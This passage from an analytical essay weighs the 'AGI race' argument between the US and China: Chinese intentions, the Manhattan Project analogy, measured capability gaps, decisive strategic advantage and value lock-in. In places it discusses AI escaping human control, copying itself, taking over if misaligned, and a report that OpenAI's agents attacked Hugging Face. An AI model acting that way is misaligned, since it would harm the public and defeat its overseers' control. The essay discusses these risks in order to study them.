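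Some analysts conclude from this kind of evidence that China isn't "AGI-pilled", meaning that it doesn't take AGI seriously as a goal. An article in The Wire China calls that a source of misconception. There is good reason for caution, because a government can push AI into factories while companies in the same country work on AGI, and some of China's leading labs say openly that they are working on it. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu, a Beijing company, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The writer's impression is that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

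In January 2026, Yao told a Beijing summit on AGI that China's main bottlenecks included lithography, the process of printing circuits onto chips. He added that Chinese researchers prefer problems already shown to be solvable. According to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, he said that once a method is proven, Chinese teams can basically work it out within months, but that few people want to explore something like continual learning when nobody knows whether it can be done.

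If Yao is right, American restraint would delay Chinese labs but not stop them from building AGI, though nobody knows how long the delay would be. They would have to find the next breakthrough themselves, which he thinks is what they do worst. Yao has reasons to stress the obstacles, since he would like more chips and bolder colleagues. Self-improving AI could also make his description out of date if it did the exploring that researchers avoid.

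### The *Qiushi* warning

In mid-November 2026, *Qiushi* published a warning about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. People disagree about how much the article reveals about policy. Some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely, to mean an "intelligence burst". The article may also express the journal's own view rather than a change in the leadership's, and it does not call for a slowdown.

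China's cyberspace regulator oversaw a safety framework in September 2024 that raised the possibility of AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. A year later, the regulator added a sudden leap in the AI's intelligence to the scenario, according to Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

Chinese officials and commentators usually combine such warnings with a refusal to slow down. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Zhong (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, accepted that loss of control was a real risk but insisted that refusing to develop AI was never the answer. According to sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said development comes first and would restrict only systems that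 might exceed their design or change their own goals. Some disagree, including Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who told People's Daily (2026) that it would be better to slow down a little and get safety right, and warned against an arms race.

The *Qiushi* article is therefore poor evidence that China would stop if America did, but better evidence that Chinese leaders can see the danger. A Party that puts control above nearly everything has its own motive to restrict a technology that might escape its control, whatever America does. For now, the public record shows a government that wants to lead in AI and won't slow down at America's request, and companies that want to build AGI. It doesn't show a state crash programme to build AGI first, though such a programme could exist in secret.

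### How the race claim spread in Washington

American politicians tend to speak of the race as fact. A forthcoming paper by Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and several co-authors traces how technology companies promoted the idea, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on that paper. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Defence contractors used the same fear to ask for more military spending on AI. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022.

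AGI became a central concern under the Biden administration, as key officials grew worried that it was imminent. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell the new president that America must win "the AI War".

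The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", describes a race for market share and influence rather than a race to build AGI. According to the plan, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. A country could win this race without building AGI, so strong sales of Chinese models would show that China is competing well, but not that it is about to build AGI. Politicians who speak simply of "the AI race" can use evidence about one race to raise alarm about the other.

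They also use the race to argue against safety measures. Vice President JD Vance worried that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn't Real*. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. His claim asserts premise 6 (our joining helps more than the added speed hurts) without arguing for it. In September 2026 the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that rushing AI rules into law would lose the race to China, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*.

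Some of those who warned about China plainly believed what they said, but repetition by many companies that stand to gain from the claim adds little evidence for it. Wang has since changed his emphasis. In November 2026, as Meta's chief AI officer, he urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

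### How believing in a race can start one

Suppose neither of two countries is racing to build AGI, but officials in one think the other is. They restrict the other's access to chips and tell their own labs to hurry. Officials in the second country conclude that the first wants to dominate them, so they spend heavily on their own chips and models. That spending gives the first country's officials the evidence of a race that they lacked at the start.

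Parts of this pattern are already visible. In September, Amodei proposed that democracies keep their lead over autocracies as large as possible so that they would have room to slow down. China's foreign ministry responded by complaining of "narratives of threat". Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that the Chinese government sees calls for a slowdown as an American attempt to assert dominance. Yang argued that outside pressure pushes China to develop its own chips and software.

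Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could comfortably slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. She argues that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and resources for capabilities. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity cannot make up for a lack of chips. If no lead ever feels large enough, the United States will never slow down, and Beijing will always face a rival that is speeding up.

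American fears did not create China's ambition, however. The State Council published its AI plan five years before Washington imposed broad chip controls in October 2022. But those fears can help turn a wish to lead into a rush. Talks such as those between Trump and Xi in 2026 give each side a chance to check its assumptions about the other.

### The German bomb

The commission called for a new Manhattan Project, but the original began as a race against Germany, which made little effort to build a bomb. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and Germany soon controlled the uranium mines of occupied Czechoslovakia. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. But in 1942, as the American project was becoming a vast industrial effort, the German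 authorities decided against attempting anything similar, and the Americans did not know about the decision.

In November 1944, Alsos, an American intelligence mission that followed the Allied armies across Europe, seized the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded from the papers that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near making one.

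Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the project because he thought that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using a bomb. When he learned towards the end of 1944 that the Germans had given up their bomb project, he had no reason to stay and left that December. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say at a dinner months earlier that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat wrote that many of his colleagues stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan and that objections could wait until afterwards, and others feared for their careers.

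The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August. The original reason for the project had gone, but by then the people running it had other reasons, and their huge organisation was close to success. The project also helped start a real race. Klaus Fuchs, another member of the British team, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949.

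A defender of the race argument can fairly answer that the physicists of 1939 were right to act on what they knew, since a German bomb would have been a catastrophe. This justifies the decision to start, but not the failure to reconsider in 1944. People who want to build AGI because of China should be able to say what evidence about China would convince them to stop.

The comparison with the bomb fails in several ways, and they don't all favour the same side. Su and Jia (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, warn that nuclear comparisons hide differences in how the two technologies work and affect the world, and that a Cold War picture of America and China leaves out everyone else. Germany had almost no bomb programme to find, whereas Chinese labs release capable models and discuss AGI in public, so a modern Alsos mission is unlikely to find that the rival doesn't exist. Atomic bombs also had no consumer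 market, but companies would have commercial reasons to build AGI even if the Chinese threat disappeared. This makes AGI's eventual arrival more likely than the bomb's was.

The remaining difference weakens the case for racing. Groves could be confident that Americans would control the bomb they built. A government that rushes to build AGI because it wrongly believes a rival is racing may end up with a system that nobody can control.

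## Would the first builder gain a decisive advantage?

Premise 2 (the first builder would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else) requires that the builder be able to impose its will on everybody, not just that it be rich, well armed or hard to catch up with. Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage, which EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines as superiority sufficient for complete world domination. The advantage depends on what others have. A technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today, so nobody can tell from an AI system alone whether it would be decisive.

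A state with a decisive strategic advantage could defeat every rival, including the other nuclear powers. Being ahead in AI means only that one builder's best models beat a rival's, perhaps for a few weeks. A company that dominates its market has a stronger position, but a government can still tax it, regulate it or break it up. Military superiority comes closer to a decisive advantage but still falls short. The United States was far stronger than the Taliban for twenty years, yet the Taliban were in power when it left Afghanistan in 2021.

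*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes the related idea of a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major matters such as taxation and territory. Bostrom's examples include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a world in which everyone follows the same self-enforcing moral code.

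A singleton is a state of the world that someone might use a decisive strategic advantage to bring about, but either can exist without the other. Countries could form a world republic by agreement, without any of them being able to conquer the rest. A state could also have the advantage and not use it. According to a reader's 2020 summary of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the United States was in this position with nuclear weapons at the end of the Second World War, but the moral, economic, political and human toll of a war of conquest was too high. (It is debatable whether the advantage was decisive, since the Americans had only about nine bombs in mid-1946.) According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom thinks many of the restraints that stop people from exploiting such an advantage would not apply to an AI. In the race argument, though, the first builder is usually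 a state, and people would still make the decision.

### The route from a lead to domination

The usual account of how a better model could lead to domination has five steps:

1. One builder's models are better than anyone else's.
2. Those models do much of the research that produces the next ones.
3. The builder's lead grows because rivals can't copy the gains as fast as it makes them.
4. It turns the lead into cyber, military and economic power.
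5. Its rivals can't respond in time.

Bostrom wrote in 2005 that an agency that gained a decisive lead through an AI breakthrough could use it to stop others from catching up. That is plausible, but most of the dispute is about how an ordinary lead would become decisive.

Even Anthropic does not consistently predict a final winner. In *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, the company warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line where one side wins conclusively. It expects a continuing contest for advantage. An authoritarian state that led such a contest could do great harm, but it would not have the power that premise 2 describes.

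### How far ahead the leaders are

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. In its data to December 2025, every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reached a similar figure. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, on nine benchmarks covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and found it about eight months behind the American frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the gap appeared to be only about two months. CAISI's figure is the better one because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that were not public, although it belongs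 to the government of one of the competitors.

Other comparisons put the two countries almost level. Bloomberg Intelligence found the best Chinese models 3 per cent behind in October 2026, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7 per cent from Stanford's AI Index. These gaps in scores depend heavily on the test. Bloomberg's figure came from LiveBench, on which DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. In late November the best American model scored 65 on a different index and the best Chinese one 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

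The gap between closed and open-weight models also matters, because anyone can download and run an open-weight model, including governments that have never trained one. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on its Capabilities Index.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks, but on long simulated attacks it only matched one released nearly seven months earlier. Barry's Epoch AI analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts its successor, GLM-5.3, six to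 seven months behind. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026) reported in December that the engineer Sebastian Raschka had found gaps in general ability of roughly two to six months at release.

All of these measurements compare only models that outsiders can test, and a lab may have something much better in-house. Still, the leads measured in 2026 are well short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes democracies can secure by 2028.

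### What a lead in months is worth

Suppose capability on some measure, such as the length of task a model can complete, doubles every four months. A builder with a lead of *L* months is then ahead by a factor of 2 to the power *L*/4. That factor is 2 for a four-month lead, about 3.4 for seven months, and 64 for 24 months.

The last figure does not mean "64 times as powerful", as CAISI's results show. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triples the odds that a model solves a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as good. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. But if DeepSeek's model already solves a task 95 per cent of the time, the same twelvefold advantage only raises success to about 99.6 per cent.

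Power also depends on how well the rival can counter it. A 64-fold advantage might change nothing if the rival keeps the relevant computers off any network, but doubling a capability might be enough if that makes it possible to break into the rival's command system.

A lead grows if the leader's progress speeds up and the follower's does not. If both sides keep doubling every four months, a seven-month lead stays at a factor of 3.4 indefinitely. If the leader's doubling time falls to two months while the follower's stays at four, the leader improves 64-fold over a year and the follower eightfold, so the leader's advantage grows from a factor of 3.4 to about 27. The follower would then need 19 months to reach the leader's level at the end of that year.

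If both sides speed up to a two-month doubling time, the ratio stays at 3.4 but the lead shrinks from seven months to three and a half. A shorter lead in months therefore doesn't prove that the follower is catching up. The narrowing that AISI found in cyber could partly reflect faster progress by everyone. Premise 2 requires an acceleration that is largely limited to the leader.

### Whether AI research is feeding on itself

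AI can do a lot of AI research without causing runaway progress, because the next improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose a new generation of models takes eight months to develop, and each generation doubles the speed of research. If each generation takes twice as much work as the one before, progress stays at one generation every eight months. If it takes only one and a half times as much work, the next generations take six months, then four and a half, then less than three and a half, and so on. In theory, infinitely many generations would fit into 32 months. In practice, something would limit progress first, most likely the supply of chips or the time that experiments take, but a lab could gain a large lead before then.

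Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation. He is in a good position to know, but he heads a lab and gave no measurement. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast is better evidence, because it comes from outside the company. If that rate lasted and no other lab matched it, the situation would be close to the example above in which only the leader's doubling time halves.

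Progress looks steadier in the public record. According to Epoch AI, the highest score on the Capabilities Index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in September 2024. Such a line is compatible with a constant doubling time on some other measure. If the doubling time were shrinking, the line should eventually bend upwards.

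Both findings could be right. METR looked inside one company, including at its unreleased models, while the index covers the whole field. The index's data also ended around the start of September, too soon to show much of a change that began in the summer. Together, the findings are good evidence that AI now speeds up AI research, but they don't show that this has become a runaway process or that one lab has pulled far ahead of the others. OpenAI also reports that its agents are doing more of its research, so the leading labs probably share some of the acceleration.

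Computing power may decide who benefits most. Labs need it to test new ideas as well as to train finished models, and they spend most of their computing budget on experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Anthropic argues that more computing power therefore produces better algorithms, and that this becomes a lasting lead once AI runs the experiments. In April, Epoch AI judged that labs' gains from using their own best models were noticeable at most, but expected them to grow within a few years. It thought these gains could widen the gap with rivals even if the rivals' share of computing power did not fall.

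### Copying, distillation and theft

Rivals might keep the gap from widening by copying the leader. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several labs produced their own within months. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months, despite having limited public information. Companies can also train their models on the outputs of a rival's model, a practice loosely called distillation. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (word fragments) from exchanges with Claude. Anthropic, which develops Claude, thinks distillation helps explain why Chinese labs remain close.

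These methods help a lab follow the leader more than overtake it. Even a lab that knew exactly how to reproduce a new model would need perhaps three months to train its own copy, and the leader would keep improving during that time. The leader can copy too, especially when followers publish their work. Researchers also do not necessarily take American methods home. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, according to Qian.

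Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, can offset much but not all of a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A leader can also limit distillation by restricting access to its models. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cyber skills, only to selected partners, so rivals had little chance to train on its outputs.

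Distillation may also fail to transfer some of the skills that matter most in a conflict. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, performed significantly below the newest frontier models. The tests included exploiting 41 known weaknesses in the Chrome browser's V8 engine. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the shortfall. That would make sense if Kimi's developers had trained it on a rival's model that usually refuses to write attacks, but nobody has shown this.

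Theft is a harder objection to answer, because a thief who gets the finished model doesn't need to train one and could erase a lead of any length overnight. But the thief still needs chips to run it. If the United States tightens its export rules, it could have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, according to one estimate that Anthropic cites. It could then run far more copies of the same model and put more of them to work on its successor.

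### From better models to power

In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard objects that people who fear a Chinese lead in AI rarely explain how it would become a decisive advantage. He is answering Amodei's warning that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Even with a better model, someone would still have to obtain the minerals, make the parts, build the factories, generate the energy and train the units that will use the drones. Bauschard accepts that the United States should keep up with China, but asks which capabilities a lead would cover, how long it would last, and whether it would overcome the other side's defences.

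Anthropic replies that a government can field a new capability in "weeks, not years". This is believable for software, since an army with 100,000 drones could quickly install better targeting software on them. But an army with only 1,000 would still need to acquire the other 99,000. Anthropic also expects AI to speed up research in semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced materials, so that a lead in models spreads to other technologies. That could happen, but new designs still have to be manufactured, and factories take time to build.

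The case for a decisive first-builder advantage is strongest in cyber power, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. Mythos Preview can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack without human help. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. The same ability also helps defenders. With access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in the whole of 2025. Whoever has such a model first gains a real advantage, because they can patch their own systems while searching for vulnerabilities in everyone else's.

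It is much less clear that this advantage amounts to domination. In one AISI test, models had to work through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. But the simulation had no active defenders and none of the defensive tools that protect a well-guarded network. Even a model that completed every step would not necessarily be able to disable a rival's armed forces. To do that, an attacker would have to break into many well-defended systems, probably all at once, and keep them out of action long enough to win.

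Economic domination looks even further off. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion of goods and services a year, so a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would have to grow about two-thousandfold to match it. A defender of premise 2 can fairly reply that disabling the armed forces of a few major powers would be enough, without outproducing the world. But the premise then depends almost entirely on cyber attacks and new weapons.

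Physical limits would also make some first builders less dangerous than others. Anthropic cites an analysis that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic presents this as an American strength, but it is also a reason to fear a Chinese first builder less. A country that reached AGI with so few chips could run fewer copies of it, and would have trouble using it to take control of the world before others caught up. But if China did reach AGI first, it might be because it had solved its chip shortage or found a way to need far fewer chips.

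The leader would also have little time to use its advantage. With a seven-month lead, it would have about seven months to test the system, build it into its armed forces, decide to use it and win before its rival had the same capability. Meanwhile, its rivals would be patching software, disconnecting vital systems, copying what they could and forming alliances. They would respond less well if they did not know what was coming, so a secret lead is more dangerous than one on a public leaderboard. But on the evidence from 2026, neither the measured leads nor the speed of AI research comes close to giving one state mastery over the others. Premise 2 requires AI research to accelerate much more sharply and the leader to keep that acceleration to itself.

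### Nuclear weapons

A state with nuclear missiles on submarines can destroy an attacker's cities, however good the attacker's AI is. To prevent this, the attacker would have to find the submarines, cut them off from their commanders or shoot down their missiles, and it would have to succeed almost completely. If it disabled 95 per cent of a rival's 300 warheads, the remaining 15 could still kill millions of people. No government could test such an attack in full beforehand.

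One reply is that the first builder might never need to attack. It could become dominant through many small gains, such as faster economic growth or influence bought in other countries, and few leaders would start a nuclear war to stop any one of them. But this takes time, which gives other states a chance to build their own AGI. A state that saw its deterrent weakening might also threaten to sabotage the first builder's AI projects while it still could.

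The other reply is that a superintelligence might find a way around nuclear deterrence that no human planner can foresee. Nobody can rule this out, so sceptics should not assume that today's weapons will always deter. Bauschard responds by asking why a state should expect to stay in control of an AI powerful enough to overcome every other source of national strength.

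## Could the first builder make its values permanent?

Premise 3 (the first builder could use its advantage to entrench its values) concerns how long the harm would last. A conqueror who ruled the world for fifteen years would do enormous harm, but the survivors could rebuild. Much of the race argument's urgency comes from the fear that the first builder of AGI could permanently prevent such a recovery.

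A first builder might entrench a ruler or ruling group, a set of institutions, or a set of values, making them very hard to remove for a very long time. Many authors call this lock-in. Any of the three can outlast the others. Mao Zedong died in 1976, but the Communist Party still governs China. Under Deng Xiaoping, the Party abandoned much of what Mao believed in, let people return to fairly normal lives, and moved the country towards a market economy.

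Lasting a long time is also different from being irreversible. A dynasty may survive for 300 years because its opponents are unlucky or badly led, even though they could have won in any of those years. Nobody could remove an irreversible regime, however well they planned. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), a report on what AGI would make technically possible, defines lock-in by predictability, so a feature of the future is locked in once far fewer outcomes have any real chance than before. The philosopher Toby Ord instead counts something as locked in when it is almost impossible to change. If a ruler could repeal a law tomorrow but certainly never will, the law is locked in by the first definition but not by Ord's, although citizens who want it repealed have to live with it either way.

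### How dictators lose power

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Milan Svolik examined authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008, which excludes natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. He could establish what happened to 303 of them. Regime insiders removed 205, or 68 per cent. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

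Svolik calls every forced removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation on coups, cites another dataset in which coups account for more than half of about 145 irregular exits from 1945 to 2015. The definitions differ, but coups are the most common cause in both counts.

Insiders are dangerous to a dictator because he rarely controls enough resources to rule alone. He shares power with generals, party leaders or rich families, and no independent court can enforce the bargains between them. If he tries to take more than his share, all they can do is threaten to replace him.

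Loyal AI soldiers, police and officials would remove much of this threat, since a plotter could no longer win them over. But somebody would still have to issue the commands and install the updates. If a plotter took over that job, the army would obey him as completely as it had obeyed the dictator. He might need only the right password to do it, while a general today may need hundreds of officers on his side. The dictator could require several people to approve each command, but then he would be sharing power again.

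Some dictators become so powerful that their allies can no longer credibly threaten to overthrow them. Svolik calls them established autocrats, and they usually lose power in other ways. A foreign occupier removed Saddam Hussein, a popular uprising removed Muammar Gaddafi, and Joseph Stalin died after a stroke. AI forces could put a new dictator in Stalin's position without years of purges, so it matters whether they would also protect him from revolt, foreign defeat and death.

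Obedient AI systems would probably help a regime most by suppressing revolt. In December 1989, a crowd of about 100,000 in Bucharest turned against the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. He ordered his security forces to disperse it, but as protests spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force. Within three days he was under arrest. Obedient machines would have kept following his orders. If AI systems also ran the power stations and ports, a general strike would achieve much less.

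Other countries can also end a regime, as they ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. AI soldiers would help such a regime fight, but its enemies might have them too. Whether AI soldiers would protect the regime from foreign defeat depends on premise 2, the decisive advantage.

AI might also help a ruler live longer by speeding up medical research. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, unpublished at the time, which found that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer. The figure is presumably so low because many dictators lose power well before old age, so ending ageing would extend their rule far more if AI also prevented coups.

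Economic failure mostly brings down regimes through the other causes. Nearly a decade of shortages helped to bring Romanians onto the streets, and a government that cannot pay its soldiers may lose them. AI forces need electricity and spare parts but no wages, so a poor regime could survive as long as it kept its data centres running. Richer countries would still be a danger to it.

Svolik's figures are about rulers, and a coup may replace the ruler but leave the rest of the system in place. After Leonid Brezhnev replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, the Soviet Communist Party kept power for another 27 years. So the figures are much better evidence about the difficulty of entrenching a ruler than about entrenching institutions or values.

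### Caplan on totalitarianism that lasts

In *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether a totalitarian order could last. He writes that the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used the rest mainly to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. A ruler with AI servants would have less need to do this, so his rule could be milder than Stalin's and still harder to end.

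The main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. In extracts from the chapter that he posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether this was inherent in such regimes or luck. He thinks the main reason was succession. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China changed course after Mao. To prevent such changes, a regime needs successors who share the founder's beliefs. But while freer countries exist, it must either expose its future leaders to demoralising outside influences or fall dangerously behind. Soviet party members could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier, and many lost faith in their own system.

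Caplan therefore fears any technology that helps to solve the problem of succession, and any political movement towards world government, which would leave no freer countries to compare with. Quoting the finished chapter on Econlib (2008), he guessed that there is a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. This figure covers every possible cause, so it isn't an estimate of how likely such a government would be if an authoritarian state built AGI first. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours says that advanced AI and other new technologies might soon make such a lasting regime possible. It is very uncertain about the odds but considers this outcome less likely than some other global catastrophes.

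Ilya Sutskever went further when he said that AI has the potential to create "infinitely stable dictatorships". According to the Lifeboat Foundation, the remark comes from interviews that the film-maker Tonje Hessen Schei recorded with him between 2016 and 2019 for her documentary *iHuman*, which the Guardian later published. During those years, he and Brockman were also warning Musk about an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever listed such dictatorships among dangers that included fake news and cyber attacks, and he did not explain how one would work.

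### How AGI could preserve a set of values

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They ask what an institution that wanted to pursue the same values for millions of years could do with such AI.

The first builder would first have to record its values exactly. Writing is a poor way to do this, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that arose after their deaths. An AI system could spend years questioning the founders about difficult cases, and the institution could then store the whole system and consult it later. Comparing digital copies can also correct errors. Suppose each copy independently has one chance in a thousand of containing a particular error. If the institution keeps three copies and goes with the majority, the chance that the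 error survives is about three in a million. With five copies, it is about one in a hundred million. Keeping copies in many places would also protect the record from any local disaster.

Next, the institution needs officials who will carry out the values. Human officials have their own ambitions and families, and they have to hand over to successors. AI officials would not have to die or retire, and they would have no private aims if developers could align them. The three authors think this is easier than the alignment problem AI labs face today, because human-level systems would be enough and an institution with no rivals could use slow and expensive methods to check them.

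Even a well-aligned system's values might drift as it learned about the world. Error correction wouldn't prevent this, because the change wouldn't come from a storage fault. The institution could reset its working systems often to limit the drift. When something new came up, it could start several fresh copies of the original, give each the facts in a different order, and have them try to reach agreement through debate. If they couldn't agree, it could pick an option that was safe if not ideal, and keep its systems away from the subject in future. In the extreme case, it could ban philosophy or halt technological progress.

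Finally, the institution must stop anyone from overthrowing it. With enough loyal AI systems, it could watch for people building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power. The authors think such an institution could last for at least millions of years, and more likely than not for trillions, unless it met a powerful alien civilisation. They are most confident about storing the values and defending the institution, and less confident about alignment and drift.

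These claims about what would be feasible depend on the large assumption that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. A first builder would have to win that position on its own, but it would not need the whole system at the start. It could secure its rule for a few decades, then use that time to secure it for centuries.

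Before *AGI and Lock-in*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, had used lock-in to argue that this may be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called his own account "pretty hand-wavy" and listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his case. He had linked to informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* fills in much of the reasoning, but nobody can test it until AGI exists, and no human institution has lasted a million years.

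### Whether the winner would control its AGI

All of this requires AI systems that do what the institution wants. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that states racing to AGI wrongly assume its builder will be able to control it. Developers can train a system to give acceptable answers, but he says they don't know, even in theory, how to make it reliably care about what people value. He compares such a system to a psychopath who knows how he is supposed to behave and does so while it suits him.

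Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply in part that a dominant institution would have all the time it wanted to align its systems. But a first builder would have to become dominant before it had that time, and it would be relying on systems it had built in a hurry. If those systems were misaligned, they might take over before anyone had time to align them. The three accept that failing to solve alignment in time would probably lead to a world under misaligned AI.

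A builder that rushes to be first might therefore entrench a machine's values, or nobody's, and that could be as permanent as a dictatorship. In the inequality behind premise 6, this outcome belongs under *L*, the harm of losing control, rather than *H*, the harm of the rival coming first. People who treat every authoritarian victory as a permanent dictatorship overestimate *H*.

The objection is weaker against a ruler with smaller ambitions. Aguirre grants that there is a case that AI at about the level of human experts would be manageable, though he is much more certain that nobody could control superintelligence. A dictator who only wants to keep his own country in order might need only human-level AI police and officials. To conquer the world, he would probably need much more capable AI, which he would be much less likely to control.

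### Rulers who change their minds, and rivals who survive

Even a ruler who could make his values permanent might not want to. If he bans religion at 50 and becomes devout at 70, he will want his AI officials to follow his new orders, so he won't have told them to enforce the ban forever. His rule would be entrenched, but his values could still change. *AGI and Lock-in* concedes that almost nobody may want to build an institution whose goals they could never revise.

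The ruler's freedom to change course helps only him, and it ends when he dies. Before then, he can choose to trust an heir or leave instructions with the machines. Many past rulers wanted to control what happened after their deaths, but few had servants who would keep obeying them, as the machines could. Even a ruler who has avoided permanent commitments for decades may therefore make one in his will.

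Rigid institutions also tend to fail when something new happens. If an institution bans research that might unsettle its values, it may miss a cure or a weapon that it later needs. Whether this is fatal depends largely on whether the institution has rivals. Japan almost completely suppressed guns during a long period when it had little contact with other countries. After an American fleet arrived in 1853, the government began to rearm, presumably because it feared conflict with well-equipped outsiders. An institution that controlled the whole world would have no outside rivals, so stagnation might do it very little harm.

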